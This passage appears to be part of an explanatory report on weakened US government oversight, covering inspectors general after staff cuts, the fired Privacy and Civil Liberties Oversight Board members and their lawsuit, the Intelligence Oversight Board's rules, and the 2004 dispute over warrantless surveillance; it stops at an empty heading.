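The best before-and-after figures come from *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group that studies the federal workforce. *Oversight diminished* compares the number of reports that cabinet departments' inspectors general listed for October 2025 to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024.

Audit reports fell by 15 percent on average, with declines at 11 departments and increases at two. The Education Department's office had the largest fall, 66 percent. Investigative reports fell by 25 percent on average, with declines at eight of the 11 departments in that comparison. By the end of May 2026, the average office had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024. That is more than Pasternak's figure of 12 percent, partly because the average gives each department equal weight, so a deep cut at a small office counts as much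 as one at a large office.

The three offices with the largest staff cuts also had the steepest declines in investigative reports:

| Office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

This suggests that staffing explains part of the decline, but it is unclear how much. Reports fell roughly twice as fast as staff at all three offices, and the rest of the decline could reflect caution, obstruction by the department or the loss of experienced people.

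The 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 is a more serious problem for the comparison. It took up almost a quarter of the six months that the Partnership measured, and no shutdown in the comparison years lasted as long. The Partnership cites the shutdown as a likely cause of late semiannual reports, which took 106 days to reach the public instead of the usual 53, but doesn't estimate its effect on the number of audits. Some of the fall in output could therefore be temporary. But many audits published that winter must have begun before the staff losses were complete, so their full effect may not have appeared yet.

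The Partnership acknowledges that its figures "track counts, not content," so a report on a single clinic counts as much as one on a whole department. The figures can't show whether a report was softened or who it was about. They also leave out the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence, whose inspectors general might have to investigate a secret AI project.

### The administration's case

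The White House told NOTUS that Trump's nominees are "highly-qualified and accomplished individuals" and that he is restoring integrity and transparency. Some of the new leaders defend a closer relationship with their departments. Brian Harrison, the acting inspector general at Housing and Urban Development, told employees that Congress meant inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary" and that their independence should reduce friction. His view has some historical basis, because the 1976 model for the office had its inspector general report directly to a secretary who wanted better information about failing programs. But Congress also required inspectors general to report to it, which suggests it did not expect secretaries always to want bad news.

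The best evidence that the new appointees still do the work comes from D'Esposito's office. In September 2026 it published a 44-page report on Chavez-DeRemer that described a "toxic, intimidating and humiliating" workplace and accused her of violating several department policies, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary*. D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, was criticizing a former Republican colleague whom Trump had put in the cabinet. However, she had left the government in April, so the report harmed the administration much less than it would have while she was in office. D'Esposito had also appeared with Trump at a campaign event in August and urged the audience to vote for Republicans.

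Other offices have continued to challenge their departments. The Justice Department's inspector general's office announced in April 2026 that it would audit the department's compliance with the law requiring the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Education Department's office reported publicly that officials had restricted its review of staff cuts. At Homeland Security, Joseph Cuffari, whom Trump had not fired, told Congress in March 2026 that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work and denied or revoked access to at least eight databases. None of these examples involved one of the former administration officials Trump had appointed, so they are mainly evidence of the resilience of career staff and older appointees.

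The administration can also point to investigations of fraud, which has always been a large part of an inspector general's job. Broadwater (2026) reports in the *New York Times* article *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* that some new appointees have focused on alleged fraud in the states, including states led by Trump's opponents. States spend large amounts of federal money, so they are a legitimate target. But an inspector general can make arrests, recover money and publish many reports on fraud in the states without ever examining a decision by the department's own leaders.

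## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after its members were fired

When a president fires an inspector general, a deputy takes over and the auditors keep working. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has no deputies to fill its members' seats. It needs at least three members to use its main powers, so Trump was able to stop it from using them in January 2025 by firing three people.

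### Why Congress rebuilt the board

Congress first set up the board in 2004 inside the Executive Office of the President, according to Judge Reggie Walton's opinion in the fired members' lawsuit. Members worked under the president's "general supervision" and served at the president's pleasure, and only the chair and vice chair needed Senate confirmation. The director of national intelligence and the attorney general could withhold information from the board on broad national security grounds.

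This arrangement broke down over the board's first annual report to Congress. White House staff made more than 200 changes to the report, according to a *Washington Post* article that Walton cited. They deleted a passage about counterterrorism programs that intelligence officials had considered "potentially problematic." Board member Lanny Davis resigned over the edits. In July 2007 he told Congress that independent oversight "simply was not possible" while the White House treated the members as its staff.

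Congress rewrote the law the following month. It moved the board out of the Executive Office and deleted the phrases that placed the board under the president's supervision and had members serve at his pleasure. It introduced the current six-year terms, the limit on members from the same party and the Senate vote on every member. Members had to be experts in privacy and civil liberties, and they could not hold another federal job. The law also required them to testify when Congress asked and to publish as much of their work as secrecy rules allow.

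Congress considered giving the board subpoena power but decided against it. If the attorney general refuses to issue a subpoena the board requests, he must explain the refusal to the board and notify the judiciary committees. Like the other watchdogs, the board can review and advise but can't give orders.

### The board's record on surveillance

The board's best-known work began after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013. A bipartisan group of senators asked the board to investigate two programs, one of which collected Americans' telephone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The government and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises national security surveillance in secret, had both concluded that the law allowed this. In January 2014 a majority of the board disagreed.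 It also found the cases that intelligence officials presented as successes unconvincing, and recommended ending the program. A federal appeals court agreed with the majority's reading of the law in 2015. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which the board said addressed most of its recommendations.

The other program operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Intelligence agencies use it to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American service providers, without a separate warrant for each person. They also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the results for a particular American. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York wrote that it had drawn its description of the program largely from the board's first report on Section 702, because many of the rules were still classified.

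In a second report in September 2023, a majority recommended that Congress require the surveillance court to approve each search for an American. Two members, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, dissented. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024 without that requirement but tightened the rules on searches. The FBI made about 57,000 searches for Americans in 2023 and 7,400 in 2025, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by the magazine *Reason*.

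The board has therefore influenced surveillance law, though its influence is hard to separate from that of courts, reporters and members of Congress. Snowden had already revealed the programs examined in its two best-known investigations. Those investigations show that the board can judge a secret program well once people are asking about it, but they are weaker evidence that it would find one on its own.

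### Losing the quorum

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats and asked them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They were the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and two members whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. LeBlanc and Felten refused and kept working until 27 January, when they lost access to their email accounts. The official then told them that their positions had ended at 5:01 p.m. on 23 January. LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's order, and the official replied, "This email serves as the Presidential action." Nobody gave a reason for the removals.

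The fifth seat was already vacant, so the firings left Williams, a Republican, as the only member. Trump could have gained control of the board without firing anyone. Franklin's time on the board was due to end on 29 January, and the party limit would have let Trump fill the two empty seats with Republicans, for a three-to-two majority. But that would have required Senate votes and probably taken months, and two Democrats would have remained to write dissents and testify to Congress.

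If Franklin alone had left, the board would still have had three members, enough for a quorum. It lost its quorum because Trump also dismissed LeBlanc and Felten. LeBlanc and Felten alleged in their lawsuit that denying the board a quorum was the "sole purpose" of the firings. That motive is harder to prove than the loss of the quorum, because Trump also removed Democrats from commissions that kept their quorums.

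That February, Williams told a technology conference that the board was still "open for business" (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). She pointed out that it had lacked a quorum several times before. During the previous gap, in 2021 and 2022, its staff had still made recommendations about the CIA's activities. The government's lawyers later told Walton that staff and individual members could also publish reports.

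Williams could prepare for a new project but not open one. A board without a quorum therefore works on projects that earlier members approved. If an agency starts a program that doesn't fit any of them, the staff can do little more than prepare. The board also can't ask for a subpoena without a majority of its members.

A sole member also has no colleagues to challenge their priorities. Williams said that the staff would examine whether the government's efforts against disinformation had harmed Americans' freedom of speech. That is a fair question for a civil liberties board, but Hendrix noted that it was also a priority for Trump. Members from the other party might have wanted the staff to spend more time on the current administration.

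The board's work on Section 702 is the best test of what it lost. The law was due to expire in April 2026, and the members had been preparing a report to help Congress decide whether to renew it. LeBlanc and Felten told Walton that the report would very probably miss the deadline without them. The government called this speculation and turned out to be closer to right, as the staff released a comprehensive report at the beginning of April.

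The board's staff found that the FBI followed the newest search rules 98.5 percent of the time, according to a contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy who favored renewing the law. The staff also worried that the rules might be discouraging agents from making legitimate searches. The law still lapsed in June, and the deadlock over renewing it continued into late July, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief* (2026).

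The staff could still gather facts about a classified program and publish them on time, but a staff report doesn't have the authority of a vote by Senate-confirmed members. In 2026 Congress also had no debate among members to draw on, as it did in 2023, when it could read the majority's case for court approval and the dissenters' case against it.

### *LeBlanc v. PCLOB*

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, arguing in their *Complaint* (2025) that members couldn't give Congress candid advice if criticizing the executive branch might get them fired. The board's statute, unlike the Federal Trade Commission's, has no for-cause clause, so the plaintiffs first had to show that Congress had protected members from removal at all.

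Walton ruled in their favor on 21 May 2025. Under *Severino v. Biden*, a 2023 D.C. Circuit decision, Congress can show that it means to restrict the president's removal power either in the words of the statute or through the agency's structure and function.

Walton found that the statute's wording did not protect members from removal. In 1897 the Supreme Court had treated a US attorney's four-year term as a limit on how long he could serve, not a guarantee that he would serve that long. Calling an agency "independent" may mean only that it is separate from other agencies. He thought the most important point was that Congress had rewritten the statute in 2007 without adding a limit on removal.

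The board's structure and function persuaded Walton that Congress had meant to forbid removal without cause. *Severino* had concerned the Administrative Conference of the United States, a body of up to 101 people that mainly advises agencies on their procedures. About half of them were government employees representing their agencies. The privacy board, by contrast, has five outside experts, a limit on how many can belong to one party, and a duty to tell Congress when the executive branch rejects its advice. It often has to criticize the administration, as it did over telephone records, and Walton concluded that its work was "operationally incompatible with at-will Presidential removal." He held that *Humphrey's Executor*, which was still binding, allowed Congress to restrict removal in this way. He declared the firings void and ordered the board to treat both men as members.

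The government had objected that inspectors general also perform oversight, yet the president can remove them. Walton answered that inspectors general work under the general supervision of an agency's head, while the board's members don't. That difference is real but doesn't fully answer the objection. Congress clearly wanted inspectors general to criticize the executive branch and still let the president dismiss them, so it may have accepted the same arrangement for the board.

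On 1 July a panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order while the government appealed. The three judges held that a statute must use "very clear and explicit language" to restrict removal, quoting a rule the Supreme Court had repeated four days earlier. They recognized an exception only for officials who decide cases, such as the members of the War Claims Commission, whom the Supreme Court protected in 1958 although their statute did not mention removal. The privacy board analyzes and advises, so its members had no implied protection.

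The panel gave little weight to the loss of the quorum. Officials had made similar arguments in *Trump v. Wilcox*, and the Supreme Court had kept them out of office anyway. On 18 July, the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the matter, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The panel was predicting who would probably win, and it left the final decision to the appeal.

| Point in dispute | Reading that protects the members | Reading that allows at-will removal |
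|---|---|---|
| The statute has no for-cause clause | Congress can show its intention through the board's design (Walton) | Congress must say so explicitly (D.C. Circuit) |
| In 2007 Congress deleted "at the pleasure of the President" | Congress wanted to end at-will service (the fired members) | Congress replaced the whole section, so one missing phrase proves little (the government) |
| Members have six-year terms | Together with the party limit, the terms show a design for independence (Walton) | A term limits how long a member may serve and guarantees nothing (the Supreme Court in 1897) |
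| The board reports to Congress as well as the president | Members must be free to criticize the president (Walton) | Only officials who decide cases have implied protection (D.C. Circuit) |

The statutory text better supports at-will removal. When Congress deleted the phrase about serving at the president's pleasure, the default rule applied, which is also removal at will. Congress had written for-cause clauses for many other agencies and could have copied one. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court* (2025) quotes the Justice Department's argument that it was "particularly implausible" that Congress would have limited removal in the 2007 rewrite without saying so clearly.

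Members of Congress may reasonably have believed in 2007, though, that giving the privacy board a form similar to other independent commissions would protect its members from removal. *Humphrey's Executor* was settled law at the time. Courts had already assumed that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission had protection although their statute doesn't mention it, and in 1993 the D.C. Circuit had thought the same was probably true of the Federal Election Commission. MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025) reports that eleven lawmakers made a related argument in a brief for the fired members, saying that at-will removal would undermine the changes of 2007. But a brief written in 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress intended 18 years earlier.

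### The appeal after *Slaughter*

The D.C. Circuit had planned to hear the appeal on 28 October 2025, but on 1 October it postponed the case until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). *Slaughter* then overturned most of the precedent that Walton had relied on. The decision may still allow Congress to protect officials who only investigate and report, but that would help LeBlanc and Felten only if the D.C. Circuit found that Congress had protected them.

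Even an explicit clause limiting removal may not be enough to protect board members. The National Labor Relations Board had such a clause and also decided cases, but Gwynne Wilcox lost her final appeal over her removal when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*.

LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer argued the appeal before a D.C. Circuit panel in November 2026 and again relied on the 2007 changes, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). A few days earlier, James (2026) had warned in a Brennan Center article, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, that the outcome could affect other agencies. A ruling that only explicit words can limit removal would leave officials with less protection at any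 agency whose statute doesn't mention removal.

A court ruling that Trump fired members illegally would no longer be enough to restore the board's quorum. Felten could have stayed until 29 January 2026 at the latest, so only LeBlanc, whose term runs to January 2028, could still return. He and Williams would make two members, and a quorum takes three. The president would have to nominate at least one more member, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The board probably still had no quorum in April 2026, since its review of Section 702 came out as a staff report.

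### The data agreement with the European Union

The firings also matter to companies that send personal data from Europe to the United States. EU law restricts these transfers unless the European Commission finds that the receiving country protects the data adequately or companies adopt safeguards such as standard contracts. In 2023 the Commission made that finding for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The privacy board reviews the limits on American surveillance that support the agreement, and Williams told the conference that her staff would continue this work. In February 2025 the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) and other advocacy groups warned Congress that weakening the board made the agreement more likely to "fail court review in Europe." *Slaughter* created a second problem because the Commission had also relied on the Federal Trade Commission's protection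 from at-will removal, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers*. The agreement was still in force in July 2026, and businesses' dependence on it is one practical reason for the White House to keep the board's staff at work.

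## The Intelligence Oversight Board, which exists by presidential order

The Intelligence Oversight Board rests on executive orders, which presidents have rewritten several times since Gerald Ford signed the first in 1976. The argument in the privacy board appeal, about what Congress meant when it rewrote a statute in 2007, could not arise here. The current rules come from the Bush White House's *Executive Order 13462* (2008), as amended by the Obama White House's *Executive Order 13516* (2009), which appears to be the latest change.

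The board is a committee of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. The president appoints up to 16 people to the advisory board, none of whom can be full-time federal employees, and picks up to five of them for the Oversight Board and names its chair. The advisory board mostly assesses how well the intelligence agencies do their work, including the quality of their analysis, while the Oversight Board examines whether that work is legal.

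### How a report reaches the president

Under the current rules, a report of possible lawbreaking passes through these steps:

1. The head of each department with an intelligence agency chooses which offices report to the board, such as the inspector general's or the general counsel's. The board issues criteria for what they must report.
2. When one of these offices learns of an intelligence activity that may break the law, an executive order or a presidential directive, it reports the activity to the board. The director of national intelligence gets a copy.
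3. The director checks that the department's head has ordered a correction and that staff have made it. If they are late, the director tells the board.
4. At least twice a year, the director sends the board an analysis of the reports, covering how serious and how frequent the problems are and whether the corrections worked.
5. The board reviews this material and makes recommendations to the president, the director and the department's head. It can investigate an activity itself or ask the director or the department to do so.
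6. The board tells the president about a possibly illegal activity if it believes that officials aren't dealing with it adequately, or if it thinks the president should know immediately. It also sends the attorney general information about possible federal crimes.

A department head who rejects one of the board's recommendations must explain why to the board or the president. Agencies must provide whatever information the board decides it needs, as far as the law permits. But the order gives the board no subpoena power, and its members are unpaid and serve part-time. The president or an aide must approve its staff.

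The director of national intelligence doesn't control the whole reporting chain, since the agencies also send their reports to the board. But the board's part-time members probably rely heavily on the director's summaries, and the office that prepares those summaries has shrunk. It had about 2,000 employees when Trump's second term began and little more than half that by the summer of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. The administration has not detailed the latest cuts, so it is unclear whether they affected the people who track the agencies' reports.

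The director also has a new job that could conflict with this one. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, recently confirmed by the Senate as director, in charge of the administration's AI policy (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton leads a panel that must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. He said that "the risk of not being first is high" (The News International, *Trump names Jay Clayton to lead new White House 'Super Intelligence' task*). If an intelligence agency used an AI system illegally, the official summarizing the reports for the board would also be responsible for keeping the country ahead in AI.

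### From Ford's order to Obama's amendment

Ford's order, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, gave the board three members from outside the government. None of them could have a personal contract with an intelligence agency, and nobody on the board's staff could work for one. Inspectors general and general counsels had to report to the board at least every three months on any activity that raised "questions of legality or propriety." They also had to report any time their agency head had ordered them not to report something.

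This last rule made it risky for an agency's head to order silence, because the order itself had to be reported. The current rules have no equivalent. They also let the department's head choose which offices report and the director of national intelligence set the schedule. Intelligence inspectors general must still take some disputes with their directors to Congress, but general counsels have no such duty.

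| Order | Members | When the board must tell the president | Who must tell the attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1976 | Three, from outside the government | At least quarterly, and promptly about serious questions of legality or propriety | The board |
| Clinton, 1993 | Up to four, from the advisory board | When it believes an activity may break the law, an executive order or a presidential directive | The board |
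| Bush, 2008 | Up to five, from the advisory board | As in 1993, but only if officials aren't dealing with the activity adequately or the president should know immediately | The director of national intelligence |
| Obama, 2009 | Up to five, from the advisory board | As in 2008 | The board and the director |

By 1993 the board no longer had a duty to report questions of propriety to the president. The Clinton White House published the order that made the board a standing committee of the advisory board and required reports on activities that "may be unlawful" or contrary to presidential orders. This test is narrower than Ford's and gives more weight to the government's own lawyers. For example, an official who accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's approval of waterboarding would have had no reason to report it as illegal, even if he thought it improper.

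Bush narrowed the test again in 2008, requiring the board to inform the president of possibly illegal activities only if they were "not being adequately addressed" by the attorney general, the director of national intelligence or the department's head. There is a reasonable case for this condition, since a president has little time and gains nothing from hearing about every unlawful search that an agency has already found, reported and corrected. But it is risky because the board depends on the agencies and the director to tell it whether the corrections are adequate.

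The condition is not very strict, because the board decides whether it has been met. Another clause requires the board to report anything that "should be immediately reported to the President." The board could therefore tell the president whatever it liked if it were determined to, or cite the condition as a reason to stay silent.

Bush also took away the board's duty to send evidence to the attorney general and gave it to the director of national intelligence, who could skip it if the attorney general already had the information. This had been the only requirement that the board report a possible crime to anyone other than the president and the intelligence agencies. AllGov's *President's Intelligence Advisory Board and Intelligence Oversight Board* describes the board after this order as "something of a paper tiger."

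Obama's amendment restored the board's duty to "forward to the Attorney General information" about activities involving possible federal crimes. It also strengthened the board's access to information by letting the board determine what help it needs, whereas Bush's order had promised such help as it "may need." Obama kept the "adequately addressed" condition and did not bring back Ford's rule on orders to stay silent, so AllGov is only partly right to credit the amendment with restoring the board's authority.

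### What is known about its record

According to AllGov, John Kennedy relied heavily on the advisory board, while George H. W. Bush and Jimmy Carter used it little or not at all. George W. Bush largely ignored it in his first term and used it more in his second. The oversight committee's record is harder to judge because its reports are secret. The FBI sent the committee 13 cases involving its own conduct between 2002 and 2004, but that doesn't show that the committee did anything useful with them.

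Long vacancies suggest that the board has often been a low priority. The advisory board had no chair for about 18 months from February 2013, and again for more than a year at the start of both Trump's first term and Joe Biden's term. In May 2013 the White House dismissed ten of the advisory board's members, which left four. Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance began appearing in the press the following month, and Obama did not name new members until August 2014.

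The privacy board, not the Intelligence Oversight Board, told the public what was wrong with the telephone records program. The Intelligence Oversight Board might have received no report on the program, because the government believed it was legal, and under the current test an agency has nothing to report if it sincerely accepts a mistaken reading of the law. The members could still have investigated on their own initiative, as the order allows, but nothing public indicates that they did.

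### The members Trump chose

On 11 February 2025 Trump named 12 people to the advisory board. The announcement, the Trump White House's *President Trump Announces the President's Intelligence Advisory Board* (2025), lists them but doesn't identify any members of the Oversight Board. Up to five of the 12 may serve on it, but the order sets no minimum, so possibly none do.

Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who led the House intelligence committee, chairs the advisory board. When Trump chose him in December 2024, he said Nunes would remain chief executive of Truth Social, Trump's social media platform (Fortune, 2024). Neither Ford's order nor the current one bars a member from having business ties to the president. At least five other members worked in Trump's first administration, including his former chief of staff Reince Priebus and national security adviser Robert O'Brien, according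 to the biographies in HS Today's *Trump Announces New President’s Intelligence Advisory Board to Strengthen National Security*. Several members run or help run investment firms, and one, Amaryllis Fox Kennedy, is a former CIA officer.

Members loyal to the president can still be good ones. A president is more likely to believe people he trusts, and Nunes had challenged an intelligence agency before, when he accused the FBI of abusing its powers to spy on a Trump campaign official. But the White House announced that the members would ensure the agencies were "working to advance the President's America First agenda," which is a different job from checking whether the agencies obey the law.

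The advisory board's most visible work so far is closer to this description than to legal oversight. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 intelligence products that the board had identified as politically biased or below professional standards. CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026) reported that the board had reviewed hundreds of products from the previous decade, and that an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director agreed with it. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that such judgments "must be made by intelligence professionals." Lawfare's *Pulling Reports Playing Politics* suggested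 that officials wanted to override nonpartisan analysts and shape their own account of the threats facing the country.

Whether or not the review was right about the 19 products, it showed that the advisory board can get classified material and change what an agency does. However, the CIA's director supported the review, and its conclusions suited Trump, who had long complained that intelligence analysts were working against him. Nobody has reported a case in which the current members told him that something he wanted was illegal.

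### A private channel to the president

A president learns most of what he knows about the intelligence agencies from their heads, who have reasons to hide their mistakes. The Oversight Board gives him a second source. Its members don't need the agencies' approval to keep their posts, and they can investigate and speak to him without reporters or members of Congress listening. An agency may also be more candid with a body that keeps its secrets. Neither an inspector general nor the privacy board gives a president quite the same help in finding out whether an agency is breaking the law or misleading him.

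The Intelligence Oversight Board depends on the president wanting the information it provides. Julia Curlee, who handled intelligence programs in Trump's White House until 2025 and spent 20 years as a CIA analyst, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *After Good Faith*, a reprint of her November 2026 Lawfare essay, that the White House "sidelines or punishes officials whose judgments it dislikes." Her main example is the war with Iran, which the president went ahead with after the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned him that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. That was a failure of policy rather than law, but a warning from the board would also go to the president.

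The board is least useful when the president is responsible for the illegal activity. Suppose a president secretly ordered an agency to spy on his political opponents. If someone in the agency reported the order, the report would go to board members who have no fixed terms and no protection from removal, with a copy to a director he can dismiss. The members could inform the president, who gave the order, and the attorney general, whom he can also dismiss. If the activity violated only an earlier presidential directive, he could change the directive.

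The members would have few ways to take the matter further. The advisory board exists "exclusively to advise and assist the President," and the order doesn't require its members or the Oversight Board to tell Congress anything. A member could resign in protest, as Lanny Davis did from the privacy board in 2007, but would still have to honor an agreement to protect classified information. Nobody could sue to make the board do its job, because the order creates no right that a court can enforce.

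A president could keep the board from working without firing anyone, by leaving its seats empty. The president could also abolish it by executive order, without a vote in Congress. Bush replaced Clinton's rules for the board with a new order that said "Executive Order 12863 is revoked." When Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, the Oversight Board survived because it was then a separate body. It is now a committee of the advisory board, so abolishing the advisory board would probably end both.

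## Government lawyers as a check on the president

The Intelligence Oversight Board usually learns of an illegal activity after it has begun. Government lawyers can object earlier, because officials normally ask them whether a plan is legal before carrying it out. In March 2004 a small group of lawyers got President George W. Bush to change a secret surveillance program that he had renewed over their objections. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, where some of them worked, had approved the CIA's harsh interrogations less than two years earlier.

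### How legal review works

An agency usually sends a sensitive plan to its own lawyers first. Career lawyers handle most questions and pass the hardest ones to the general counsel. In the armed forces, military lawyers called judge advocates advise commanders on questions such as which targets they may lawfully attack. If a plan involves several agencies, their lawyers compare views, often in meetings led by the National Security Council's legal adviser.

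Disputes between agencies and questions about the president's constitutional powers tend to go to the Office of Legal Counsel. According to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies, the office mainly writes opinions for the attorney general and the president's counsel. It also reviews every executive order before the president issues it. The president appoints the office's head with the Senate's consent, and by custom several lawyers check each opinion before it goes out. The attorney general and the president can both overrule the office, and the president can also choose not to consult it.

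An opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can stop a plan or protect the people who carry it out, because the department also decides whom to prosecute. If the office concludes that a plan would be a crime, anyone who goes ahead risks charges, perhaps under a later administration. If it approves the plan, its opinion protects employees even if later lawyers find the reasoning wrong, because prosecutors would have to charge them for following the department's own advice.

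No law required the attorney general to certify George W. Bush's surveillance program. But Alberto Gonzales, Bush's White House counsel, told the Justice Department's inspector general that the attorney general's signature would reassure the National Security Agency (NSA), which had never done anything like it, and the private companies that helped. He added that, for "purely political considerations," the signature would also be useful if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program.

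### One lawyer for a secret program

Bush authorized the program in October 2001 and renewed it about every 45 days. It let the NSA intercept international communications without a court order if one party appeared to be linked to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 normally required a court order for such surveillance inside the United States. The program also included other activities that the government kept secret for much longer.

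President George W. Bush personally decided which lawyers could know about the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. Until May 2003 the only one in the Office of Legal Counsel was John Yoo, a deputy. Yoo's superior, Jay Bybee, did not know the program existed and learned of Yoo's work on it from the press. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the program on the day he first heard of it, and Yoo finished his first opinion on it in November 2001, after it had begun. Ashcroft asked to bring in his deputy and chief of staff but never got permission. Jack Goldsmith, who later led the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote in a 2007 memoir that before he arrived even the NSA's lawyers could not see the Justice Department's legal analysis.

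Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's constitutional power to gather intelligence to defend the country. He also claimed that Congress had never clearly said it wanted FISA to limit warrantless searches for national security. His successors found serious gaps in the argument. Yoo did not mention that FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, a provision suggesting that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), a leading case on what presidents may do against the will of Congress, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Yoo described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover everything the agency was doing.

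The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate." A second reader might well have caught the 15-day provision, because the lawyers who replaced Yoo and Bybee noticed that it was missing once they could read the file.

Lawyers at the CIA helped the program continue. Every renewal relied on a CIA assessment of the terrorist threat, and the lawyers checked whether the draft made a "compelling case." If it didn't, they asked the analysts for more information or a revision. The analysts did not know at first what the assessments were for. When another office took over the drafting, people involved began calling the assessments the "scary memos."

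### The dispute of March 2004

Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and persuaded David Addington, the vice president's counsel, to let Goldsmith see the program. Philbin and Goldsmith developed a new legal argument based on Congress's 2001 vote to authorize force against those behind the September 11 attacks, but it justified only some of the surveillance. In December they warned the White House, where officials said they would "agree to pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, learned of the program early in 2004 and shared their concerns.

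On 4 March Ashcroft agreed with them too. Later that day he entered the hospital with severe pancreatitis, which left Comey as acting attorney general. The authorization was due to expire a week later. Offices of Inspectors General reconstruct what followed:

- On 6 March Goldsmith and Philbin told Gonzales and Addington that certain activities should stop. A day later the White House officials replied that they disagreed.
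- On 9 March Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension so that Ashcroft could recover, and Goldsmith refused to recommend one. At a meeting without the objecting lawyers, Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the program without the Justice Department. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, answered, "I could have a problem with that." Cheney later warned Comey that he was putting thousands of lives at risk.
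- On 10 March White House officials briefed eight congressional leaders and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the leaders agreed that the program should continue, which three of them later denied. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, took the authorization to Ashcroft's hospital room. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had arrived first. Ashcroft described his legal concerns and said that Comey was now the attorney general.
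- On 11 March Bush renewed the program anyway, with Gonzales certifying its legality. The new text asserted that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode FISA.
- On 12 March Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone. Mueller said he was considering resigning.
- On 16 March Comey wrote that the department still could find no legal basis for some activities. Gonzales replied that Bush had "addressed definitively" what the law meant for the executive branch.
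- On 17 March Bush changed some activities and ended others that the department considered unlawful.

Legal argument alone had failed by 11 March. In the days around the renewal, Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Ashcroft's chief of staff expected Ashcroft to resign too. Mueller wrote that he would withdraw the FBI from the program and would have to resign if Bush ordered the bureau to keep taking part without further legal advice. If the attorney general, his deputy and the FBI director had all left in an election year, Congress and reporters would have demanded to know why, and the program might not have stayed secret.

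The joint report gives no reason for Bush's change of mind. In his 2010 memoir he wrote that he feared a mass resignation in wartime and thought of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the top two Justice Department officials left rather than fire the Watergate prosecutor. Learning more about the objections probably also influenced him. On 12 March, Comey had the impression that Bush had not been fully told of them, although the president's staff had known about them for weeks.

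Much of this account depends on notes and testimony from the people who objected. Gonzales gave the investigators his version, but Ashcroft, Addington, Card and Yoo declined to be interviewed or did not respond. The inspectors general had no power to make former officials talk.

Though he was one of the objectors, Goldsmith advised Comey on 12 March that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, including an acting attorney general. On this view, a lawyer whom the president has overruled can only comply or leave. Comey then chose not to order the FBI to stop cooperating. Mueller took a firmer position and told Bush that he had his own duty to make sure the FBI acted legally, which "a presidential order alone" could not satisfy.

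The dispute also led to smaller changes than its drama suggests. In May 2004 Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion on the revised program, and the interception of international calls continued under presidential authority until early 2007. Reporters learned from documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 that the dispute was mainly about collecting data on Americans' emails in bulk. That collection resumed in July 2004 with the approval of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Forcing the White House to get a judge's permission was an important change, but the lawyers had not ended the practice.

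### What the public did not know

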